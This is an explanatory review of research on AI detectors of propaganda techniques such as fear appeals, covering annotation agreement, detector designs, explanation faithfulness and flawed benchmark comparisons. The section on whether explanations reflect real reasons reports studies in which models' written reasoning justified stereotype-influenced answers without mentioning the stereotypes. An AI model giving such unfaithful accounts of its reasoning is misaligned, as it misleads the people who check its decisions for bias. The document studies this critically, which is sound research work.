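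Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, found that when two annotators had marked almost the same words, they seldom disagreed about the label if it was loaded language (4%) or appeal to fear (9%). They disagreed half the time for red herring and whataboutism. For appeals to fear, the difficulty again seems to be deciding whether to mark a passage at all.

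Stefanovitch and Piskorski attributed most of the disagreement to mistakes. Some annotators had apparently not read the guidelines thoroughly. Some media analysts relied on background knowledge or treated the task as fact-checking, both of which the guidelines prohibited. However, they thought some disagreements over loaded language and name calling reflected cultural differences in how people perceive words. This exception is significant because these two techniques account for 42.4% of all spans.

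If disagreement is noise, every passage has a right answer, and better training and more rounds of checking will bring the labels closer to it. For example, if some articles contain 100 fear appeals, and two annotators each independently notice 60 of them and mark nothing else, they would find about 84 between them. A perfect detector would mark all 100, so against the combined labels it would have a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. Against one annotator's labels, its F1 would be 0.75.

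The 2023 guidelines also told annotators to leave a passage unmarked if they had doubts about it, so a detector that flags a borderline fear appeal will tend to lose points, even if many readers would agree with the flag.

If disagreement reflects real differences between readers, some passages have no single right answer. Suppose 60% of readers would call a sentence an appeal to fear and 40% would not. A detector that must answer yes or no can agree with at most 60% of them, however much it is trained. Consolidation still produces one label, but that label records what a small group of annotators settled on. A detector that matches these labels better than a new annotator would may have learned the group's habits without being any better at recognising appeals to fear. Keeping every annotator's answer and testing whether the detector can predict the 60% figure would be more informative for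 such sentences.

Whether disagreement is error or a real difference between readers depends on the question that annotators have to answer. Deciding whether a sentence uses a threat as a reason to reject a policy is largely a matter of applying a definition, so it makes sense to treat most disagreement about it as error. Readers will differ, though, in how frightening they find the sentence. The crowdsourcing result can be read either way. If annotators are asked to spot techniques, those who don't see propaganda in views they share are making a mistake, because a fair warning can still be an appeal to fear. If they are asked whether the passage is manipulative, they may disagree with other readers about whether the danger is real.

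The published agreement scores, such as a gamma of 0.28 or an alpha of 0.342, can't be converted into an F1, so they don't show how high a detector could score. A better guide would be a new annotator's F1 against the final labels, calculated the same way as a detector's.

Some evidence suggests that detectors are more accurate on techniques that human annotators agree on. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that, with a few exceptions, classifiers did best on the techniques that annotators found easiest. In tests by Piskorski and colleagues, a fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.50 on loaded language and 0.37 on appeal to fear, but only 0.06 on whataboutism and 0 on red herring. Confusing labels may not be the only reason for the gap, because the collection has 9,857 examples of loaded language but just 170 of whataboutism and 253 of red herring.

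## How language-model detectors work

Detectors use annotators' labels and definitions in different ways. To compare the main designs, take an invented sentence about a vaccine:

> This poison could put your child in intensive care.

An annotator would probably mark "poison" as loaded language and "could put your child in intensive care" as an appeal to fear.

### Tagging words with an encoder

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole passage at once and turns each word into a list of numbers. BERT, the model behind Prta, is an encoder. The numbers for a word depend on the words around it, so "poison" has different numbers here than in "Keep rat poison in a locked cupboard". A small extra layer uses these numbers to choose a tag for each word. In a common scheme, B marks the beginning of a span, I marks a later word inside it, and O marks a word outside any span:

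| This | poison | could | put | your | child | in | intensive | care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B | B | I | I | I | I | I | I |

Another classifier then labels each span with a technique, using the span and its context. The 2020 competition divided the task this way. A single model can do both jobs at once by assigning tags such as "B-fear" and "I-fear". During fine-tuning, a training program compares the model's tags with the annotators' and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

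If the tagger misses a span, the classifier that names techniques never receives it. A scheme with one tag per word also can't represent overlapping spans, so it couldn't record both labels if an annotator marked the whole sentence as an appeal to fear and "poison" within it as loaded language. An encoder gives a probability for each tag but no explanation.

Encoders are small and old, but they are still competitive at finding exact passages. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on the same English news sentences in *ProBel*, using the 23 techniques of the 2023 list and giving partial credit for overlapping spans. A fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.227, against 0.196 for GPT-5 with instructions and no examples. The best English score was 0.255, from Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized generative model fine-tuned to list the spans and their techniques. All three scores are low,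 though a program that marked the whole of every sentence with the most common technique would have scored only 0.038. Appeals to fear were among the harder techniques to detect. When a version of the fine-tuned Qwen model only had to name the techniques in a sentence, its F1 was 0.440 for loaded language and 0.121 for appeal to fear.

Fine-tuned encoders can also do badly on material unlike their training data. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a BERT model on about 40,000 articles and posts to recognise disinformation, then tested it on two collections of more recent articles. Its F1 was 0.485, lower than all five prompted models in the comparison. They did only limited tuning, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

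### Prompting for a yes or no

A prompted detector answers in words, which makes it harder to identify the exact span where a technique occurs. If the model misquotes the example as "could put your kid in intensive care", a program searching the original for that passage won't find it. Many prompted detectors therefore only have to decide whether a technique occurs somewhere in the text.

PCoT, the method that Modzelewski and colleagues developed, starts with a question of this kind. The prompt defines the six groups of techniques from the 2023 list, along with the techniques in each, and requests a yes or no and an explanation for every group. For the example sentence, a model might answer:

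| Group | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Yes | "Poison" is a loaded word for a vaccine |
| Justification | Yes | A threat to the reader's child serves as a reason to refuse |
| Distraction | No | |

The model would give similar answers for the other three groups. Modzelewski and colleagues tested several versions of this prompt on 536 news articles with human labels. A prompt that only named the groups had an average micro-F1 of 0.664 across five models. Adding the definitions raised it to 0.722. Using six separate prompts, each with the definitions for one group, did slightly worse than the combined prompt, at 0.689.

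PCoT then prompts the model to judge whether the text is disinformation, giving it the text again along with the model's own analysis. The average F1 over five models and five collections of news and posts was 0.815, compared with 0.711 for ordinary prompts that skipped the analysis. Keeping only the yes-or-no answers from the analysis, without the explanations, reduced F1 to 0.799. Doing everything in a single prompt reduced it to 0.765.

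The detailed list of techniques contributed less than these figures suggest. When the prompt contained only a general definition of persuasion, the five models' scores averaged 0.791, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came without the list. The main benefit seems to have come from having the models analyze persuasion at all.

The models detected at least one group of persuasion techniques in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones, so persuasion alone is weak evidence of disinformation. Simplification, distraction, manipulative wording and attacks on reputation were more closely associated with disinformation, but justification, the group that includes appeals to fear, was about equally common in both kinds of text. Because that group also includes appeals to authority, this result doesn't show whether fear appeals alone are more common in disinformation.

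The method was much worse at detecting disinformation in texts where the models had found no persuasion, with an F1 of only 0.392, against 0.847 elsewhere. Part of the gap arises because disinformation was rarer among those texts, which tends to lower F1. But the method also relies on finding persuasion techniques, and a calmly stated falsehood contains none.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. For the example sentence, the model might write that the sentence predicts serious harm to the reader's child, that it gives no evidence or probability, and that this matches the definition of an appeal to fear. The model would then copy out the span. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so the steps can change the answer.

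Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reliably improve propaganda detection. When Kmainasi and colleagues had GPT-5 reason before answering, its F1 for identifying propaganda spans rose from 0.184 to 0.218 in Arabic but fell from 0.196 to 0.180 in English. They also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on chains of thought written by GPT-5. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.668 at deciding whether an English sentence contained any propaganda, compared with 0.735 when it was trained on several tasks without the chains. GPT-5 had seen the correct answers before it wrote the chains, so they justified known answers and may not have been much use as examples of how to find one.

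Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, tried to improve the chains themselves. Their method, ReCoT, doesn't change the model. It builds up a pool of worked examples, as follows:

1. For each training article, the model gets the name of one technique, writes a chain of thought and extracts any spans it finds. A program scores the spans against the annotators' labels.
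2. The model tries the article again, this time with chains from other articles as examples. The main version used two.
3. If the new spans score higher than the old ones, the new chain replaces the old one in the pool. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. An article whose chain has improved becomes slightly more likely to serve as an example for others.
5. After 25 rounds, the model receives a few chains from the pool, typically three, as examples when it reads a new article.

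Suppose the first chain for our vaccine sentence led the model to extract only "intensive care". A later chain, informed by how another article's fear appeal linked a threat to a victim, might lead it to extract "could put your child in intensive care". The later chain would replace the first because its span overlaps more with the annotator's.

The pool's score on the training articles cannot fall, because step 3 rejects any change that lowers it. Some of the rise will be due to luck, since each article gets 25 attempts. Only results on new articles can show whether the chains have become more useful.

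Afroz and colleagues tested ReCoT on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and on a new Indian collection, INDI-PROPspan, which has 1,266 news articles about the protests against the Citizenship Amendment Act and the farmers' protests. Nine annotators marked 3,922 spans with 20 techniques. Their average F1 against one another was 0.63, though this figure comes from only 20 articles with 46 spans, some of which Afroz and colleagues had picked because they were ambiguous.

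The table gives the average F1 across techniques, with partial credit for overlapping text. Mistral and Qwen are language models that anyone can download.

| Method | Indian news | Western news |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| Mistral, one example | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| ReCoT, best result of the main version | 0.364 (Mistral) | 0.200 (Qwen) |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

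On Indian news, ReCoT beat all the other prompting methods and reached 88% of the fine-tuned model's score. The gap was wider when the scoring gave more weight to common techniques, with ReCoT at 0.347 and the fine-tuned version of the same Mistral model at 0.538. On Western news, ReCoT did no better than a prompt with a single example. GEPA, another automatic method of improving prompts, scored 0.233 there.

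Afroz and colleagues suggest that ReCoT did worse on Western news because those articles cover many unrelated subjects, so the examples seldom match the article the model is given. But when they used chains from the Indian collection on the Western articles, the Mistral model scored 0.185 to 0.224, compared with 0.155 to 0.172 using chains from the Western collection. Indian protests are surely no closer in subject to an article about the US military than other Western news is, so mismatched subjects can't be the whole explanation.

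Two other results make the comparison less certain. A version of ReCoT that chose its examples at random, without favouring improved chains, reached 0.378 on Indian news, so step 4 may be unnecessary. The order on Indian news reversed under the scoring method of the earlier competitions, which also gives partial credit. ReCoT scored 0.277, while the fine-tuned model, which Afroz and colleagues call an "upper bound", scored 0.210.

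### ExTax and its seventeen attributes

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, combine prompting with a fine-tuned classifier. ExTax decides whether a text is disinformation, a term they extend to misleading information that someone spreads for profit. Along the way, it produces a profile of the text with 17 attributes:

- the six groups of persuasion techniques that PCoT uses
- five emotions: fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness
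- six kinds of narrative role, such as "Deceptive Subversives" (plotters and liars) and "Marginalized Sufferers" (victims and scapegoats)

No existing collection has human labels for all 17 attributes, so Luo and colleagues had four commercial language models label the texts. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Qwen3.6 Flash. Each answered yes or no for every attribute and was told to answer no when unsure.

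The prompt for emotions describes them as techniques "designed to bypass rational thinking". It defines fear as language that makes readers feel scared or threatened, often by stressing immediate risks, and anxiety as language that creates uncertainty about future safety. Unlike the 2023 technique list, it gives anger and anxiety separate labels. But because it treats every emotional appeal as manipulation, it has no separate label for a justified warning.

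When the models disagree, ExTax uses a label between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the share of models that answered yes. Their disagreement, *H*, is the binary entropy of *p*, which is 0 when all four agree and 1 when they split evenly:

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The final label, *y*, is then:

y = p(1 − aH) + 0.5aH

The constant *a* controls how strongly disagreement pulls the label towards 0.5. Suppose three of the four models find fear in the vaccine sentence, so *p* = 0.75 and *H* = 0.811. With an illustrative *a* of 0.2, *aH* is 0.162, and:

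y = 0.75 × 0.838 + 0.5 × 0.162 = 0.71

Luo and colleagues used *a* = 0.1896, which also gives 0.71. With four models, there are only five possible labels:

| Models answering yes | p | H | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula makes little difference here, and nearly all the softening comes from averaging the votes. The formula leaves unanimous votes and even splits unchanged, and moves a three-to-one split by only about 0.04.

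A smaller model then learns from the soft labels. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, converts the words into numbers, and three small classifiers learn to predict the persuasion, emotion and role labels. For our sentence, the emotion classifier would learn to give fear a value near 0.71. A final classifier combines the 17 predicted values with RoBERTa's representation of the text and labels the text as disinformation or reliable. Luo and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only about 267,000 of the system's 357 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

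### What ExTax's scores measure

Luo and colleagues tested ExTax on the same five collections as PCoT, and ran several other systems for comparison. These are macro-F1 scores for telling disinformation from reliable texts:

| System | Overall | Posts | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExTax | 0.846 | 0.955 | 0.797 |
| PCoT | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.844 |
| RoBERTa with a simple classifier | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
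| DRES, which uses word frequencies | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.619 |

ExTax has the best overall score because of its lead on posts, but PCoT scores nearly 0.05 higher on articles. All the posts come from two collections of Covid-19 material, and Luo and colleagues trained ExTax on other texts from those collections. Three of the article collections were new to ExTax. PCoT had no such training. The table therefore can't separate the effect of text type from the effect of training on similar material. DRES does nearly as well as ExTax on posts using little more than word counts, which suggests that familiar vocabulary explains much of the performance on posts.

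Luo and colleagues also added the parts of ExTax one at a time, a procedure known as an ablation study, and recorded the overall macro-F1 from a single training run of each version:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa with a simple classifier | 0.779 |
| Adding the part that combines attributes with the text | 0.790 |
| Adding learned weights for word positions | 0.797 |
| Adding the four-model vote and softened labels | 0.814 |
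| Adding one learned "prompt" vector | 0.754 |
| Using two such vectors | 0.864 |
| Using three (the full system) | 0.842 |

The prompt vectors are extra lists of numbers that the system learns, not written prompts. Varying the number of vectors changed the score by up to 0.11, more than any other change in the table. Two vectors gave the highest score, but Luo and colleagues chose three because the system then recognised 81% of the disinformation instead of 75%, though it also raised more false alarms on reliable texts.

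The vote added little. The full system scored 0.842 with labels from all four models and 0.839 with labels from Qwen3.6 Flash alone. Scores varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so this difference could easily be chance. The ablations don't test the softening formula separately from the vote. They also don't include a version without the emotions, so it is unknown whether labels for fear or anger helped ExTax detect disinformation.

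The scores also don't show that those labels are right, and no person checked them. Luo and colleagues measured how well ExTax's predicted attributes matched the labels from the four models, and the average macro-F1 was 0.449. The match was only 0.257 when Grok supplied all the labels, compared with 0.503 for GPT-5 mini, yet the system scored higher on disinformation with Grok. A system can apparently do well on disinformation while predicting the attributes poorly, so it would be a mistake to call ExTax a fear detector with a macro-F1 of 0.846.

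### Whether the explanation is the real reason

Most of these designs, apart from the plain encoder, offer some explanation of their verdicts. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark for explaining hate speech detection, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, which is how believable it is, and its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's decision process. Suppose a detector flags the vaccine sentence and explains that "poison" is meant to frighten parents. The explanation is plausible, but the flag may have come from "your child" if those words appear in many of the fear appeals the model has learned from. A simple test is to replace "poison" with "vaccine". If the detector still flags the sentence just as confidently, "poison" can't have been essential.

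The prompts for ExTax ask for a yes or no before the explanation. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation can't have caused the answer, although a model that reasons privately first might have used the same reasons to reach its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models generate explanations by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how they reached their predictions, so the explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. Asking for an explanation can also change the detector's verdict.

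Writing the reasoning before the answer, as in ReCoT, avoids the problem of order. Afroz and colleagues argue that an explanation is trustworthy only if the detection depends on it, and they designed ReCoT to meet this condition. But a model can write a chain of thought and still base its answer on something else. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which stereotypes influenced models' answers, but the chains of thought often justified those answers without mentioning the stereotypes. It also cites tests by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who found that models' reliance on their written reasoning varies by task and is often lower in larger models. A political detector could similarly flag a sentence partly because it names a particular party, but give the loaded wording as the reason.

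ReCoT's own examples show that fluent reasoning is weak evidence of a correct answer. Afroz and colleagues used three refined versions of the method to look for a straw man in an article that describes a protester shouting slogans while other people were applauding health workers. All three versions produced orderly, step-by-step reasoning and identified a straw man. The first marked the claim that the protester had "riled against the people", the second marked a sentence about partisan interests, and the third marked both. Their F1 scores against the annotators' labels were 0.71, 0.10 and 0.55.

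However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others predict what those models will do, which would be surprising if the explanations had no connection with the decisions. Some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, but most of the unfaithfulness seemed to reflect difficulty in putting the relevant ideas into words rather than an attempt to hide bias. In PCoT, removing the explanations lowered the F1 by 0.016, so they do seem to have had some influence on the later verdict about disinformation. This does not show that the earlier answers about persuasion were based on them.

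ExTax's profile is more closely connected to its verdict than a written explanation is, because the 17 values feed directly into the final classification. The classification also uses RoBERTa's representation of the text, so the verdict can rest on patterns that the profile doesn't show. One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a post made up largely of hashtags about vaccines and past epidemics, which ExTax correctly classified as disinformation. The post's profile includes hope, sadness and manipulative wording, but none of these identifies a false claim, and many honest posts about a pandemic would have a similar profile. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether such profiles help fact-checkers.

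Human ratings mostly measure how plausible an explanation is. Nine experts and eleven other people rated 20 of ReCoT's reasoning chains before and after refinement. The share of ratings that called the reasoning clear rose from 15% to 67%, and the share of expert ratings that said it stuck to the right technique rose from 0% to 83%. But the experts had also annotated the collection, and people can't tell from reading a chain whether the model used it. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, annotators gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of about 4 out of 5. They rated faithfulness among other qualities, but they too could judge only the text of the explanations.

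Automatic scores have the same limitation. Kmainasi and colleagues measured how similar their detector's explanations were to reference explanations, which another model had written after seeing the correct labels. The fine-tuned model scored 0.718 in English. Randomly chosen explanations of other sentences scored 0.63 against the same references, so much of the score comes from the general similarity between explanations of propaganda.

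A detector can give a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a system that flags hate speech and explains why. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation was often fluent and tended to include extra, sometimes irrelevant details to justify the mistake. Some annotators also said that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

A detector's explanation can help readers even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict. A reader who is told that "poison" is a loaded word for a vaccine can look at the sentence and agree or disagree. But someone checking whether a detector treats two political parties alike can't rely on its explanations. A better test is to swap the parties' names in the same sentences and compare the verdicts.

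## What benchmark tests show about accuracy

Researchers have published very different F1 scores for detecting appeals to fear in the same collection of news articles, the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Jose and Greenstadt report 0.16 for the best prompted model they tried and 0.48 for a specialised system from the 2020 competition. Creanga and colleagues report 0.64 for Gemini Flash 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google. The three detectors were given different tasks, so these scores don't show that prompted models were once far behind specialised systems and have since overtaken them.

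### Finding, naming and checking a whole article

Imagine a news article of forty sentences, one of which is "This poison could put your child in intensive care". A test of fear detection could use the article in any of these ways:

- Finding the phrase. The detector gets the whole article and has to pick out "could put your child in intensive care" and label it as an appeal to fear.
- Naming the technique. Somebody has already marked the phrase, and the detector only has to choose the right technique from a list.
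- Checking the article. The detector gets the whole article and decides whether it contains an appeal to fear anywhere.

Detectors have the most room for error when they must find the phrases themselves. They can miss a phrase, flag a harmless one or stop at the wrong word. A naming test rules out these mistakes because it gives the detector only phrases that annotators have marked. When the task is to check a whole article, a detector can make mistakes and still get full credit, for example if it overlooks the threat to the child but wrongly labels a remark about the weather as a fear appeal.

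The scores rise accordingly, for loaded language as well as fear:

| Task | System | Appeal to fear | Loaded language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Best prompted model in Jose and Greenstadt | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Finding | Fine-tuned BERT from 2019 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Naming | Winner of the 2020 competition | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Checking the article | Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

### An unequal comparison

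Jose and Greenstadt tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six techniques, asking them to list the phrases that used a given technique. GPT-4 did best overall, with an average F1 of 0.16 across the six. GPT-3.5 scored best on fear, also with 0.16, when the prompt had it state what it knew about the technique before answering. The other thirteen combinations of model and prompt all scored below 0.12 on fear. Some combinations produced many false alarms. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 found 43% of the fear appeals, but only 5% of the phrases it flagged were correct.

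Jose and Greenstadt compared these results with an average of 0.67 for a system by a team called ApplicaAI, and concluded that the language models performed inadequately. But the 0.67 comes from the 2020 competition's contest for naming techniques, which was separate from its contest for finding phrases. Systems in the naming contest received phrases already identified as propaganda, according to Da San Martino and colleagues. Their report lists ApplicaAI's naming scores on 75 development articles, and these match Jose and Greenstadt's figures for all six techniques, including the 0.48 for fear.

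*ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how the system used this help. In one version, special markers show where the phrase begins and ends. In another, a small extra network processes only the words inside the phrase. ApplicaAI built a different model, a RoBERTa-CRF, for the other contest, which involved finding the phrases. Jose and Greenstadt mistakenly apply that name to this system. In the same 75 articles, the RoBERTa-CRF completely missed a third of the phrases and captured only 23% in full. For fear appeals, it missed 25% and captured 18% in full, even though it didn't have to identify the technique.

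The 0.67 is probably also slightly too high, because teams could submit as many times as they liked on the development articles and see their scores. ApplicaAI's overall naming score fell from 0.70 on those articles to 0.64 on the final test articles. The score for fear is based on only 44 phrases.

The fine-tuned BERT system that the makers of the collection released in 2019 is a fairer comparison for the prompted models, because it also had to find the phrases. Jose and Greenstadt included it as a lower bound. It averaged 0.14, slightly below GPT-4. BERT did much better than GPT-4 on loaded language but scored zero on name calling, where GPT-4 reached 0.32. In the 2019 competition, where systems had to find and name eighteen techniques in one step, the best F1 was only 0.25. The organisers split the task in two the next year, partly because the scores were so low.

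Afroz and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having systems from two of the 2020 teams and prompted models all find and name phrases. The system from one team, aschern, had averaged 0.66 on Jose and Greenstadt's six techniques when the phrases were already marked. When it had to find them too, it averaged 0.17, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for GPT-4o mini with ordinary prompts. The other team's system scored 0.09. The specialised systems' large lead disappeared when all the systems did the same task, but the fall from 0.66 to 0.17 isn't due to the change of task alone, because Afroz and colleagues also used a different scoring formula and a longer list of techniques.

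Later work repeats the unequal comparison. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites an F1 of 0.62 for the winner of the 2020 competition. That figure was ApplicaAI's naming score before the organisers corrected a scoring error. The paper then cites Jose and Greenstadt, among others, as evidence that language models do significantly worse.

### Several tasks on the same sentences

Kmainasi and colleagues labelled the same sentences for several tasks, so their collection allows a cleaner comparison. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these tests. The table shows F1 scores on English news sentences. They gave the two commercial models only instructions, but fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all the tasks at once. The last column gives the score of a program that always answers with the most common label or, for phrases, marks the whole sentence.

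| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fine-tuned Qwen | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain any propaganda? | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Which of six groups of techniques does it use? | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Which of 23 techniques does it use? | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Which phrases use which technique? | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The same model can have an F1 of 0.66 or 0.20 on the same sentences, depending on how precise its answer has to be. The table's rows use different versions of F1, so the exact size of the drop doesn't mean much. A simple program can score well above zero, so zero is not always the right baseline. On Arabic, a program that gave every sentence the most common technique scored 0.47 at naming techniques, while GPT-5 scored 0.31 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.30 with the same prompt as in the table.

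### The claim of a new record

Creanga and colleagues' F1 of 63.62 out of 100 can't be compared with scores from the 2020 naming contest, so it doesn't support their claim to the best result so far. The contest asked systems to name the technique in a marked phrase. Creanga and colleagues openly changed the task, having their models read a whole article and list which of the fourteen techniques occurred in it. This changed the inputs, the correct answers and the kinds of errors a model could make.

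The score of 63.62 would not be a record even if the tasks were the same, because ApplicaAI has 63.74 in the corrected results. The organisers made the correction after the competition, when they found a bug in their scoring program. Creanga and colleagues used the older figure of 62.

They also mislabel Gemini Flash 2.5's score of 63.62 as a macro-F1. It is a micro-F1, the harmonic mean of the model's overall precision (53.75) and recall (77.93). The macro-F1, which averages the model's scores on the fourteen techniques, is about 52.

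Every recall score that Creanga and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/358, which implies that the correct answers consisted of 358 article-technique pairs. If these pairs came from the collection's 90 test articles, a program that listed all fourteen techniques for every article would have an F1 of about 0.44. Gemini's 0.64 is clearly better, but by less than the score alone suggests.

Creanga and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with a fine-tuned model is more useful. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft, for the same article-level task. It scored 63.18, practically the same as Gemini, which had seen no labelled examples. They retrained only DeBERTa's last layer and the classifier on top of it, so fuller fine-tuning might have put it ahead. But at least on this task, a short prompt matched a detector that needed hundreds of labelled articles.

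### Common and rare techniques

Five of the models in the study scored 0.94 or 0.95 on loaded language, by far the most common technique. Jurkiewicz and colleagues counted 325 phrases that use it in the 75 development articles, more than four per article on average. Most articles probably contain at least one, so a model that always answered "yes" would usually be right.

For any technique, a program that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of articles that contain the technique. If that share is *p*, then:

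F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If nine articles in ten contain loaded language, a program that labels every article as containing it gets an F1 score of about 0.95. The models' high scores therefore don't show that they can recognise loaded language, although they may well be able to.

By contrast, the best model scored 0.21 on bandwagon, and Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 0.18. The development articles contain only five bandwagon phrases, even though the category also includes *reductio ad Hitlerum*. When a technique is this rare, a few false alarms sharply lower precision.

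To see how much frequency matters, suppose a detector is equally good at recognising both techniques. It finds 80% of the articles that contain a technique and wrongly flags 40% of those that don't. Out of 100 articles, 90 contain loaded language and 5 contain a bandwagon appeal:

| | Articles that contain it | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 90 | 72 | 4 | 0.87 |
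| Bandwagon | 5 | 4 | 38 | 0.17 |

This could explain much of the difference between 0.95 and 0.18, though bandwagon may also be harder to recognise. Scores on rare techniques are also unstable. ApplicaAI's naming score for bandwagon was 0.80 on the development articles and 0.08 on the test articles.

Results for appeal to fear lie in between. Gemini scored 0.64, which a rule of always answering yes would match if about 47% of the articles contained a fear appeal. The share is likely to be lower in the 75 development articles, which contain 44 fear phrases, several of them probably in the same article. It may be higher in the test articles, which have more marked phrases. Gemini probably recognises fear appeals better than this rule does, but it is unclear by how much. GPT-4o scored 0.48 and Llama 3 scored 0.07.

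### Asking for explanations

Creanga and colleagues tried each prompt in two versions. The basic version asked for a list of the techniques in the article, and the other also asked the model to explain why each technique was present. The effect on GPT-4.1 was dramatic:

| GPT-4.1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| List with explanations | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

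Converting the percentages back into counts shows that GPT-4.1 named 472 techniques with the basic prompt, 253 of them correctly. When it had to explain its answers, it named 924, 339 of them correctly. Requiring explanations added 86 correct answers and 366 false alarms, and the model then named more than two and a half times as many techniques as the annotators had.

Creanga and colleagues suggest that the models may have been overthinking. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it called for reasons why a technique was present but never for reasons why one was absent. A long article nearly always contains some passage that could justify a label, such as a strong adjective for exaggeration or a quoted official for appeal to authority, so a model searching for reasons to apply a label will often find them.

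Creanga and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting, but they asked the model to name each technique before explaining it, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering.

Not every model reacted like GPT-4.1. Recall rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for GPT-4o, fell from 0.33 to 0.24 for GPT-3.5, and barely changed for Gemini Flash 2.5, whose F1 fell slightly to 0.62. Anyone who adds a request for explanations to a detector should therefore measure its false alarms again.

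### Sentences from parliaments and Telegram

All the English results above come from news. Piskorski and colleagues tested detectors on debates in the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments and on Russian posts from Telegram, a messaging app. Their collection has 222 documents with about 7,400 marked phrases. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, single sentences and no examples, and asked which of the six broad groups of techniques each sentence used.

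Micro-F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, and macro-F1 from 0.20 to 0.29. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, did best on Bulgarian and Polish. Results varied more between groups of techniques than between models. When the models judged each group separately, they scored up to 0.56 on attacks on reputation, but between 0 and 0.38 on justification, the group that includes appeals to fear.

In PCoT's tests, prompted models averaged a micro-F1 of 0.72 on the same six groups. But those models judged whole English news articles, and most groups appear somewhere in a long article. With a single sentence, a model has less context, and a guess of "yes" is much less likely to be right. The languages, sources and prompts also differ, so it would be wrong to blame the lower scores on Slavic languages or political debate.

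Piskorski and colleagues also fine-tuned an encoder for each language to recognise individual techniques. On appeal to fear, the F1 was 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.41 in Polish and 0 in Russian, where the encoder had fewer than 40 examples of fear to learn from. Fear appeals were rare in the test sentences, with 13 out of 500 in Bulgarian and 32 out of 460 in Polish, so always answering yes would have scored 0.05 and 0.13. Relative to that baseline, the Bulgarian and Polish encoders may well have done better than Gemini did on articles, although Gemini's F1 was higher, at 0.64. With so few fear appeals in the tests, a handful of different answers would noticeably change any of the encoders' scores.

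### Persuasion written by AI

People now use language models to write persuasive text, so detectors will increasingly encounter it. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduced Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 texts in six languages, to test how well they handle it. The source texts were persuasive writing by people, taken from news articles and, for English only, from diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Four language models then paraphrased each text, rewrote it to be more subtle or more forceful, or wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary.

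Four models then judged whether each text was persuasive, again without examples. The table gives the F1 scores of two of them on English news:

| Persuasive texts | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased by AI | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten by AI to be more subtle | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten by AI to be more forceful | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Written by AI from a summary | 0.90 | 0.81 |

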